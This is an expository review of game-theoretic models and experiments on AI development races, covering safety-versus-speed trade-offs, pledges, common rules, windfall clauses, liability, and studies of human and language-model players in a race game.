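In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability determines the hazard, so the follower does no harm by racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) drops this assumption. In its model, two states gain knowledge by chance over time, and each can deploy a technology at any point or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build is the most dangerous choice, but a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

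A simplified case shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose it is sure to lose if it does nothing, but deploying now gives it a 19 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Its payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, where *e* is the enmity between the states, and −1 if there is a disaster. Deploying is worthwhile if 0.19*e* is more than 0.11(1 − *e*), which means an enmity above 0.37. If the laggard's chance of winning were only 5 percent, enmity would have to exceed 0.69.

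Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a capable, hostile laggard can be more dangerous than a tie. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful AI system more safely, and it has a better chance of winning if it waits. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up.

Safer technology can make such a race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. If the risk is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which they wait while one is ahead and use a weaker, safer version if they become level. If one state starts ahead and safety research lowers the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent, the model's probabilities imply that the overall risk of disaster rises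 from about 4 percent, in the safest equilibrium, to 17 percent. Further safety improvements lower the overall risk, because the states are already deploying as recklessly as they can.

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs imply something similar. In the example with α = 2 and β = 1, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 would put it below the first cutoff, and two firms that could have paced safely would race until a disaster occurred. Raising the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 instead lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. Safety research therefore supports restraint in this model when it shortens the wait for safe development, but can undermine restraint when it only makes reckless development less dangerous.

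## Which commitments hold when the prize is steep

When developers can respond to each other, both may hold back in equilibrium, but they could just as well race. Commitments can help them reach the better equilibrium, or change the payoffs where no equilibrium with restraint exists. These commitments range from one company's promise to a law that binds every company, and a steep prize weakens some more than others.

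### How much patience restraint requires

The standard test comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two developers choose whether to hold back or race. Each earns R if both hold back and P if both race, and a developer that races while its rival holds back earns T. Suppose both promise to hold back until somebody cheats and to race forever after that, which economists call a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Keeping the promise is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so the promise holds if

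δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With R = 3 and P = 1, a developer that could earn 5 by cheating keeps its promise if δ is at least 0.5. If it could earn 9, δ must be at least 0.75, and if it could earn 21, at least 0.9. A developer therefore needs more patience to keep its promise when the reward for cheating is larger, but no finite reward rules out restraint by itself.

δ also depends on how quickly rivals notice, because a period is the time a developer can race before its rival responds. If the payoffs are yearly rates of profit and a developer discounts the future at 30 percent a year, it would keep its promise with a monitoring lag of up to 28 months when cheating pays 5, but only 4 months when cheating pays 21.

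The condition assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once its rival responds. If the lead is permanent, the cheater earns more than P during the punishment. The table shows the lowest δ at which the promise holds:

| Payoff from cheating | Cheater earns 1 when punished | Cheater earns 2 | Cheater earns 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

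In the last column, the cheater earns as much during the punishment as it did under restraint, so no developer that discounts the future at all would keep its promise. A prize that goes permanently to whoever gets ahead has this effect because the race ends before anyone can punish the cheater.

A shared danger makes mutual restraint easier to sustain because it makes mutual racing worse. If P, the payoff from mutual racing, falls from 1 to −15, the δ required for a developer that could earn 21 by cheating falls back to 0.5. But the threat to race is credible only if a developer would rather race than hold back once its rival has started.

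### One developer's pledge

A developer that promises to slow down regardless of what its rivals do lowers its chance of winning. Whether this makes the race much safer depends on how the rivals respond. The University of Chicago's article on the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reports that rivals should slow down too if the pledge is credible, which can leave every firm better off. A slower, safer competitor gives the others more time and makes losing less dangerous, so they have less reason to hurry.

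The effect can be very small. In the earlier two-firm race, which uses invented numbers, each firm spends 24 percent of its resources on speed. If one firm commits to 23 percent, its expected payoff rises by 0.3 percent and its rival's by 6 percent. If it commits to 20 percent, its payoff falls by 2 percent and its rival's rises by 28 percent. The rival hardly slows down in either case, and benefits mainly because the committed firm is less dangerous.

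In Gan's model of competing developers, rivals may even speed up. If the developers start level and one slows down a little, the others also slow down only if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize, B is the value of the business that each developer keeps anyway, and N is the number of developers. Two developers always meet the condition. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with five, more than fifteen times.

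The condition reflects two opposing effects. When one developer slows down, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But if their chances were below one half, they are now closer to the point where a month's head start raises those chances most. With only two evenly matched developers, each already has a chance of one half, so the incentive for caution is stronger. A larger prize also favours caution because more of what a developer could lose depends on winning. Decisiveness affects how strongly rivals respond to a small pledge but not whether they slow down or speed up.

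With three developers and a prize of three times B, Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, so a slight slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others. If one developer instead slows drastically, cutting capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, the share under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three make the same cut. Gan's formulas imply that the developer's chance of the prize falls from one third to about 1 percent and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting the lower risk. If it pledges to cut only to 10 percent, it keeps a 19 percent chance of the prize, but the probability of catastrophe falls only to 68 percent.

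### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A developer risks less if its pledge lapses when a rival races. Fudenberg and Koh study such a pledge in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where two firms can pace themselves to match progress in safety work. Both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. If each can see the other's capability immediately, this grim trigger sustains pacing without outside enforcement, provided both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

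But companies can hide their internal models, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag. A firm that cheats can race unseen during the lag. It then keeps the lead it built, because its rival cannot develop faster than full speed.

The longest lag at which pacing still holds depends on the payoffs. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example from the previous section, with a hazard of 9 percent a year, a discount rate of 30 percent, and safety advancing at half of racing speed. As before, *b* is the rate at which the prize grows with a firm's own capability, and *k* is how decisive the contest for shares of the prize is. The approximation holds for firms that are nearly level.

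| Growth of the prize *b* | Decisiveness *k* | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1 | 2 | 73 months |
| 1 | 4 | 23 months |
| 1 | 8 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 2 | 18 months |
| 1.8 | 2 | Pacing fails at any lag |

When the prize is more decisive, rivals have to detect cheating sooner, but restraint remains possible if they can do so. If profit accelerates fast enough, though, pacing is impossible however good the monitoring is.

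The lags in the table are long because profits in this example grow by only 10 to 18 percent a year when both firms race. If the growth, discount and hazard rates were all ten times higher, the limits would be a tenth as long, or about 7, 2 and 1 months for decisiveness values of 2, 4 and 8. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by revealing progress before release.

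Racing remains an equilibrium whenever monitoring lags, even if the lag is short. Under a trigger commitment, a false report of cheating could also start a permanent race. Developers could reduce this risk by promising a shorter punishment, but that would deter cheating less.

A pledge to stop if a rival stops doesn't settle who stops first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible and that each firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. If delays tend to be long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. If they tend to be short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to wait for confirmation that the other has done so.

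Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever can both be equilibria. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because waiting for the rival to stop becomes more attractive than stopping unconditionally. Once detection is fast enough, immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again. A modest improvement in transparency may therefore weaken a conditional pledge.

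### Rules that bind every developer

A common rule on speed would bind all developers at once, and in Gan's model it removes both business stealing and the hazard externality. Companies may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to keep up with rivals, according to the University of Chicago article.

Even with this rule, developers would be tempted to cheat. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to follow the common pace would not hold, because each developer's own hurdle for accepting delay would still be far higher than the rule's. Someone has to detect violations and respond early enough to make a difference.

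*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how quickly a country could catch up by secretly breaking an agreement between two countries to pause frontier development. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to copy as the gap closed. But computing power keeps growing during the pause. If the follower waited 24 months before breaking the agreement, it could catch up in 5.7 months, although the capability gap would be the same as at the start.

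The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In the example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also do verified safety research, the limit moves from 18.9 to 25.5 months. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs, but the agreement weakens because chips keep accumulating during a pause on research.

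Gan finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would have to get at least 6.9 months ahead to gain a decisive lead. In a winner-take-all race, where any lead wins the whole prize, detection always comes too late.

One objection to rules that bind only domestic developers is that foreign rivals will overtake those developers. In Gan's example, a leading country that stopped completely would have 12 months before a rival overtook it. But two of the domestic rules Gan tests raise the global risk of catastrophe, even though they lower the leader's own risk of causing one. This is because they slow the leader mainly at the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

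*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international coalition whose restrictions would extend to research that advances frontier AI or could undermine verification. It acknowledges that the agreement could fail if countries stay out or member states run secret projects.

Regulators could instead require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, without limiting their speed. When Gan raises this share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall to about 46 percent if developers kept their original speed, judging by Gan's results for more productive safety research. But they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power because a safer path gives them less reason to delay.

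This probably overstates how much they would speed up, since Gan's developers do not count revenue from customers during the race and now use all their computing power for safety and capability research. On the other hand, real companies might relabel capability research as safety research to meet the requirement. Combining a required safety share with a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4.1 percent.

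### Making the prize less steep

None of these commitments reduces what a winner gains, and this can be a problem near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that reliable monitoring reassures both sides while neither is close to deploying AGI. But a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system of its own. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

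In the paper's model, players should deploy only when their combined expected benefit is positive. The invented values used earlier were a deployment cost of 10, an 80 percent chance that the AGI is safe, and a loss of 200 for each player in a catastrophe. With these values, the follower must receive 44 percent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too soon. If each player would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, the required share is 49 percent. With an equal split, neither player gains by going first.

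A windfall clause is a promise by developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Because the winner keeps less and everyone cares somewhat about the causes that receive the money, winning and losing become more alike. In the formula for the leader's safety, enmity is multiplied by

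(1 − τ) / (1 − τ(1 − v))

where τ is the donated share of the prize and *v* is the value that firms place on a donated dollar relative to one they keep. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, a *v* of 0.75 gives these results:

| Share donated | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
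| 50% | 0.46 | 44% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The leader gains by promising most of the prize because its rival then has less reason to take risks to win, so the leader can be safe and still win. In this example, the leader would benefit from the 80 percent clause at any *v* above about 0.31, and from some clause that brings complete safety at any *v* above 0.2. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway would only lose by signing.

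The more decisive the race, the more of the prize firms have to donate to make it safe. If the firms are evenly matched and luck affects who wins, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, complete safety requires donating 80 percent of the prize at a decisiveness of 10 and 95 percent at 40. Under winner-take-all, evenly matched firms would have to donate the whole prize.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm has to go first. A winner might become powerful enough to escape the courts, but they argue that firms have strong reasons to find a credible way to commit, and that most would still want the clause after learning who is ahead. This shows that firms have little reason to leave during the race, but once a firm has won safely, the clause has served its purpose and the firm would be richer without it. Transferring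 part of the prize in advance, for example through shares in one another's companies, would make the promise harder to break.

Another objection is that companies will invest less if they have to share the rewards, and sharing does slow research in Gan's model. If the prize falls from a half to a quarter of the industry's value, developers cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 49 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* replies that the benefits lost through delay are finite and recoverable, while a global catastrophe may not be. That argument is strong if the extra time makes AI safer, but not otherwise. Some of the lost research would also have served only to take the prize from a rival.

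Immediate publication leaves the prize intact but prevents anyone from getting ahead. Gan shows that if every developer immediately publishes its capability findings and all build on the same frontier, each developer's chance of the prize no longer depends on its own research. Its research also speeds up everyone equally, so it receives the same share of the gain from arriving earlier as of the added hazard. Developers therefore choose the same pace as they would under a common rule, even without a limit on speed.

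The result requires complete and immediate publication. With a three-month delay, a developer could stay three months ahead, which multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.25 in Gan's baseline and by 1.57 if the contest is twice as decisive. Each developer would also prefer to read its rivals' findings while hiding its own, so somebody would have to check for unpublished research. Publication would also help foreign rivals, who already learn a great deal from the leader in Gan's two-country model. Sharing findings only among domestic developers would reduce this problem but require strict control over access.

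### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the danger it creates for others. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a penalty that falls only on the player that deploys discourages players from deploying first, but the shared harm from a catastrophe does not. The paper finds that for players to wait until deployment benefits them jointly, the penalty for an unsafe deployment must be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, or 400 in the example above.

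No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no one alive to collect the money. The paper therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The necessary deposit could then be smaller than the paper's formula implies. The formula assumes that a developer pays only if its AGI proves unsafe, which has a probability of 20 percent in the example. If the developer were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 80 would deter it as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 400.

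Even so, developers cannot afford a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, and according to the paper, liability is most useful for serious but survivable accidents. Smaller deposits still deter some deployments. But if losing the race means losing everything, a developer may be willing to forfeit its deposit to win.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a company without enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Insurance could help, because insurers can inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them, fund safety research, and lobby for stricter regulation. But insured companies may take less care because someone else pays for accidents, and insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurers' efforts outweigh these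 effects.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends that governments require the major developers to insure specifically against catastrophes. An insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, which would give it a financial reason to insist on their safety as well as its own.

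Liability and insurance make developers account for the hazard they impose on others, but leave the prize as steep as before. In Gan's baseline, perfect liability, under which developers count all the hazard they cause, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent. It would still help if the contest were twice as decisive, but would lower the probability from 81 percent only to about 55 percent, a figure interpolated from Gan's results.

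### How the commitments compare

| Commitment | What others need to verify | Does it survive high decisiveness? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | That the developer really slows down | Poorly; the developer gives up most of its chance of winning, and rivals continue |
| Conditional pledge | Rivals' internal progress, within the longest tolerable lag | Yes, if detection becomes faster as decisiveness rises; fast detection cannot save it if profit accelerates too quickly |
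| Common rule on speed | Computing power and research at every developer, including secret projects | Yes, if there is time to respond before a cheater's lead becomes decisive |
| Required safety share | That computing power reported as safety research is used for it | Only as a partial protection, because developers still race |
| Windfall clause or prize-sharing | The winner's profits, with a way to collect them | Yes, if the shared part grows with decisiveness; not if the winner can escape enforcement |
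| Immediate publication | That developers keep no capability findings private | Yes, but even short delays then matter |
| Liability and insurance | Safety before deployment, and the ability to pay | In part; a developer may accept the penalty if losing costs more |

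## Experiments and studies of other contests with steep rewards

Whether a commitment holds depends on how people respond to a steep prize, and most of the models so far assume that people calculate their best response. Experiments can test this assumption with small sums of money. Researchers have also studied scientists, racing drivers and fund managers who compete for steep rewards. A test of convex returns has to compare steeper rewards with flatter ones, and only some of this work does.

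### A race game and its predictions

The best-known experimental game about AI races comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers work towards a prize over a series of rounds, and each chooses in every round whether to work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main examples, and saves the cost of precautions. But a developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers copy strategies that earn more than their own, the usual assumption in evolutionary game theory, instead of calculating a best response.

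If the prize is worth far more than what the developers earn along the way, the predictions follow from simple arithmetic. Let the prize be worth 1 per round of safe work. Two safe developers share it and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish 1.5 times as fast, so they get 0.75(1 − p) each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.5(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing.

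Both developers are better off working safely if *p* is above 33 percent. But safe work spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 78 percent. When *p* is between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe work spreads even though everyone would earn more if all worked safely.

The result changes if the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about what they earn in each round. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, give the payoffs for this case. With their parameter values and no chance that unsafe work is found out, the limits are:

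| Main source of earnings | All gain from working safely if *p* is above | Safe work spreads if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The final prize | 33% | 78% |
| Each round's sales | 50% | 64% |

The range of risks that creates a dilemma is 44 percentage points wide when the prize dominates and 14 points wide when sales dominate. In this model, a steep final prize therefore makes the conflict between private and joint interests more common. Once the prize dominates, however, making it larger does not change either end of that range.

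The dilemma is so wide partly because luck doesn't affect who wins. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a 2020 extension of the model, notes that developers who ignore safety always take the prize from safe ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues find less unsafe work when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. They find almost no improvement in networks where every developer has the same number of rivals. Frontier AI probably resembles the second case, since a handful of companies all compete with one another.

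According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe work in the model can suppress fast development even where the risk is low enough to justify it. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment reduces unsafe work without suppressing fast development where the risk is low.

### People in an AI race

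Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online. Participants competed in pairs, each running a company. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. After each round, each player saw what the other had done. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

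In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

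These rules imply the following average earnings per player in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe once against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, constant unsafe play is a bad idea against a safe rival, but a single unsafe choice is very profitable. It puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, and adds only a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the riskiest treatment.

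Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the data did not support this. The risk people accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race either.

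The higher rate in the 10 percent treatment is also hard to interpret. The researchers added this treatment after seeing the first results, and a larger share of its players were South African (67 of 97, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent treatment). Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between the treatments are no longer statistically significant.

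An evolutionary model fits these results only if it assumes a great deal of random behaviour. Its four strategies are to always choose safe, to always choose unsafe, and to copy the rival's last choice after either a safe or an unsafe start. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, its only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. But the model leaves out the strategy of choosing safe until the fifth round, when the race can first end, and unsafe from then on. Against a rival that starts safe and copies, this strategy would earn about 64 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. The model therefore probably overstates how well a high risk discourages unsafe choices.

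### Do people take risks because they are behind?

The rival's last choice was the best predictor of unsafe play. A player's odds of playing unsafe were more than twice as high when the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their analysis does not establish causation.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant if the analysis includes the player's first choice, and not significant otherwise. After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect disappeared or reversed. Across all situations combined, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe, perhaps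 partly because unsafe choices had put them ahead. The researchers examined these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

The experiment compared behavior at three levels of risk under the same winner-take-all prize of 100 points, which did not depend on the winner's margin. It therefore did not test whether a convex payoff or a steeper prize makes people less careful.

### Language models playing the same race

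In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game with the same prize. They gave the rates of unsafe play at each maximum risk for five models, which stand here beside those of the human players:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
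| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded more strongly to risk than people did, and the two small OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Two larger models from Anthropic played fairly safely overall. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time. The Opus 5 figure is an average across risk levels, and the model chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

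People also varied much more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted all players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games fell into just two. GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done, so a model can match the human average while following quite different rules.

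The models' choices may be weak evidence about the incentives in the game. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, understood the race. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state after a move only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters, Qwen's play depended on which letter stood for which choice. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test of understanding for the seven models in the main comparison.

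In races with more players, the number of competitors had no clear effect on how often the models chose the unsafe option. With three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. The earnings in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these small differences may have other causes.

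### What happens when the prize is steeper

Economists have varied how the prize is awarded in simpler contests without a safety choice. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020), 144 students competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points under three rules. Under the steepest rule, the player with the better performance won the whole prize. Under the second, a lottery decided the winner, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of total performance. Under the third, the players divided the prize in proportion to performance.

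Players chose an effort between 0 and 100, which cost them the square of the effort divided by 100. The computer multiplied each effort by a random number to get the player's performance. In half of the sessions this number lay between 0.5 and 1.5, and in the other half between 0 and 2, so luck mattered more. Each student played 20 rounds under every rule, with a randomly chosen opponent each time. The average spending shown here follows from the average payoffs that Cason and colleagues report:

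| Prize rule | Role of luck | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted spending | Observed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance wins | Smaller | 71 | 62 | 50 | 43 |
| Lottery | Smaller | 35 | 51 | 12 | 30 |
| Proportional shares | Smaller | 35 | 45 | 12 | 23 |
| Best performance wins | Larger | 50 | 51 | 25 | 29 |
| Lottery | Larger | 31 | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| Proportional shares | Larger | 31 | 42 | 10 | 21 |

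People put in the most effort when the prize was steepest, and less when luck mattered more, as tournament theory predicts. But they responded less to the change in the prize than the theory predicts. When luck mattered less, replacing proportional shares with winner-take-all was predicted to quadruple spending, but spending rose by about 90 percent. This was mostly because people spent nearly twice as much as predicted when they shared the prize.

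On these figures, moving from winner-take-all to proportional shares is predicted to cut spending by 76 percent, but the observed cut is 47 percent. A windfall clause or another way of sharing the prize would still help, though perhaps by less than predicted.

Part of the reason may be that people like winning for its own sake. When Cason and colleagues offered a prize of zero, almost 60 percent of the students still paid something to win, and those who paid the most also tried harder in the real contests. Enjoyment of winning may also explain why people tried 9 to 14 percent harder in the lottery, where one person won everything, than when the prize was shared. Theory predicts equal effort because an extra unit of effort adds the same amount to average earnings under both rules.

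A steep prize can also keep weaker competitors out. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) found that proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize, and that they discouraged weaker entrants less. The effect of a steep prize on total effort therefore depends on whether the competitors are already committed to competing. The main AI developers have already entered, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to them, while the second may be more relevant to companies deciding whether to start training frontier models.

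A prize also becomes steeper when a tie is worth less. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, ran an experiment in which firms advanced step by step through research. They increased competition by lowering the profits of firms that were level with each other, which made getting ahead more valuable. Level firms then invested more, and firms that were behind invested less, especially when time was short. As a result, fewer industries remained level. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying the reward for a small capability lead, but faster research in the experiment put nobody in danger.

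### Laboratory patent races

Kassab and Xie ran 470 races among 94 participants to test whether followers give up, as patent-race theory predicts. Players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round and needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20. In theory, as in the earlier example with hidden steps, tied players should both choose 2, while a leader at least two points ahead should choose 1 and the follower should drop out.

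Players with a modest head start of two or four points won about 95 percent of the time. Players who were behind still made some effort, averaging 0.84 in long races and 0.96 in short ones, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and about 1.7 for level players. These averages include positions only one point apart, where theory allows the follower to keep trying. Even so, many followers seem to have continued when they should have quit, which put leaders under more pressure than the theory suggests.

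In Zizzo's 2002 test of Harris and Vickers's race model, competition also did not turn into monopoly as the gap between players widened. Players who were level invested more near the finish, as predicted, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race advances. If AI developers behave in the same way, a clear leader cannot count on its rivals giving up, and may have less room for caution than patent-race theory implies.

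Kassab and Xie describe two other experiments that suggest how far to trust the equilibrium predictions. Breitmoser and colleagues ran patent races with no fixed end and found that players reacted less to changes in the incentives than standard theory predicts. A model in which people make mistakes, but costly ones less often, fitted the results much better. Silipo let players choose between cooperating on research and competing. Players who were level were more willing to cooperate at the start than players who were not, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. His players cooperated on speed, not safety, but the result suggests that an agreement made early in an AI race could fail when the prize is near.

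### Scientists who fear being scooped

Scientists compete to publish a discovery first, and haste can reduce the quality of their work. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit these structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of quality, such as how well a structure fits the experimental data.

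Hill and Stein used information available before a project began to predict how much attention its result would attract. Projects with more potential drew more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The lower quality might have arisen because these projects were harder, so Hill and Stein looked at research groups whose funders wanted many structures solved and cared less about who published first. The link between potential and low quality was weaker in these groups, so competition to be first probably explains part of the loss of quality.

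They also measured the penalty for losing such a race. The archive keeps a structure confidential until its release, so they could find teams that had independently finished the same structure before either result was public. Both teams were so close to the end that which one came first was largely a matter of chance. The losing team was only slightly less likely to publish, but it was nearly a fifth less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about a fifth fewer citations. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much larger penalty.

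The prize for being first was far from winner-take-all, but scientists overestimated the gap between first and second place. This may be the most useful result for AI, because a developer decides how much to rush based on what it believes second place is worth, and it may overestimate how much it would lose by coming second. If so, good evidence about that loss could make a race safer without changing the rewards. The comparison is limited because a second paper on the same protein still has scientific value, while customers may have little use for a second-best model.

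### Racing drivers and fund managers

Motor racing comes closer to the safety problem because a reckless driver endangers others. In a 1992 study of two American racing series, Brian Becker and Mark Huselid found that drivers performed better when the spread of prize money between high and low finishers was wider, but also drove more dangerously. They based their measure of danger on caution flags, which officials use to slow the field after accidents or when there is a hazard on the track.

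Becker and Huselid followed the same drivers through races with different prizes, so differences in skill between drivers cannot explain the results. But organisers do not set prizes at random. The richest races may also be the fastest or most prestigious, and either could lead to more accidents. The study is good evidence that large prize gaps and dangerous driving are correlated, but weaker evidence about how much of the danger the prizes cause.

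The closest field test of convexity is Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison's 1997 study of American stock mutual funds between 1982 and 1992. Fund companies charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they profit when investors move money in. At some levels of performance, a further gain attracted more new money than an equal loss drove away, while at other levels it attracted less.

Where this curve was convex, funds stood to gain from taking more risk. Chevalier and Ellison estimated the curve, used each fund's return through September to work out whether more risk would benefit it, and compared its shareholdings in September and December. Funds tended to change the riskiness of their holdings in the direction that would benefit them under the estimated curve. Because the study compares each fund with itself a few months earlier, lasting differences between cautious and bold managers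 cannot explain the result.

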